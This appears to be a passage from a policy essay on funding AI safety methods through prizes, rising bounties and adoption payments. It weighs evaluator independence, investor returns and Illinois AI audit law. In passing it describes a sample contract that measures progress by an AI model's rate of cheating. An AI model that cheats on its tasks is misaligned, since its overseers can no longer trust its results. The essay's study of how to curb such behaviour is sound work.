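METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a checker depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but METR states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. A fund can't base payments on reports that an interested company can block. According to IFP's essay on hardware, a tester without full access also can't be sure that a result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model afterwards.

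Replicators could avoid this by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. IFP's report puts these about eight months behind the most advanced models, so a method might pass when tested on an older model and fail on the latest. A developer that wants the subsidised price might therefore have to give the replicators access to its current model. The developer could ask them to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have no control over their verdict. Some developers would refuse these terms, and the fund couldn't pay for them to adopt the method.

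### Paying too late or too much

Researchers may not have the money to wait for a prize. In the sample contract, a team that spends $3 million gets $250,000 of it up front. If it becomes the only supplier, it collects up to $45 million from adoption, on average about three years after spending its money. Investors who want a 10% yearly return would back the team if they thought it had at least an 8% chance of getting that far. Investors who want 30%, as backers of risky young companies might, would need a 13% chance. A university group with no investors would need larger grants.

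The results might also come too late to matter. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI systems to take over all AI research by 2028, a year before the sample contract's first adoption payment. If they are right, a five-year contract would be too slow, and short bounties for nearly finished methods would be better. But these companies are trying to make their forecasts come true, so a funder might reasonably offer both.

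A harder objection is that AI systems may already be able to reach any goal clear enough to score. IFP reports that in an Anthropic experiment on an open AI safety problem, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If the sample contract's target were a problem of this kind, the donor could pay tens of millions of dollars for a week of computing.

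Replying to a similar comment, the LessWrong essay's author said that AI systems do best when every small improvement raises the score, and that prizes would suit problems with a clear finish line but no measure of partial progress. That may be true now, but models keep improving, and the sample contract tracks partial progress by measuring the rate of cheating.

A better approach is to start the price low and raise it over time. Suppose a bounty opens at $100,000 and doubles every three months until someone claims it. If the work takes only a few days of computing, rivals will claim the bounty almost at once. If nobody can do the work cheaply, the bounty keeps rising, and it reaches $25.6 million after two years if still unclaimed. A team with no rivals could wait for the price to rise, so this works best when several teams can do the work.

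Better AI also makes checking cheaper. OpenAI used AI agents to find faults in SWE-bench Pro that would once have been too costly to look for, and Delaney expects AI systems to help judge future prizes. Even very cheap research cannot replace a factory for tamper-resistant devices or make a company adopt a method that slows its product.

### Whether audit laws create buyers

Health ministries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine for their own people. An AI developer has less reason to pay for safety because other people would suffer much of the harm from unsafe AI. A purchase commitment that depends on adoption therefore needs a source of demand, which new state laws in the United States might create.

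In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers. Audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before will need one every year. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

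Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI requires such an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California has therefore created no buyers so far, even for audits.

The Illinois law will create a few buyers of audits, but probably not many buyers of safety results. Developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors check whether they follow it, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A developer that promises little can pass easily, and the prospect of an audit may lead developers to promise less. A new safety method helps a developer pass only if it achieves something the developer has already promised in its plan.

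The fines add little pressure. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. One year of the method in the sample contract would also cost a developer $1 million, so avoiding one fine would barely cover the price, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

The law could still help a fund that pays for adoption. The fund could pay the subsidy only if the developer writes the method into its published plan. From 2028 an Illinois auditor would then have to check whether the developer used it, at no cost to the fund. The value of that check depends on how closely auditors look, and they have a reason not to look too hard because the developer hires them.
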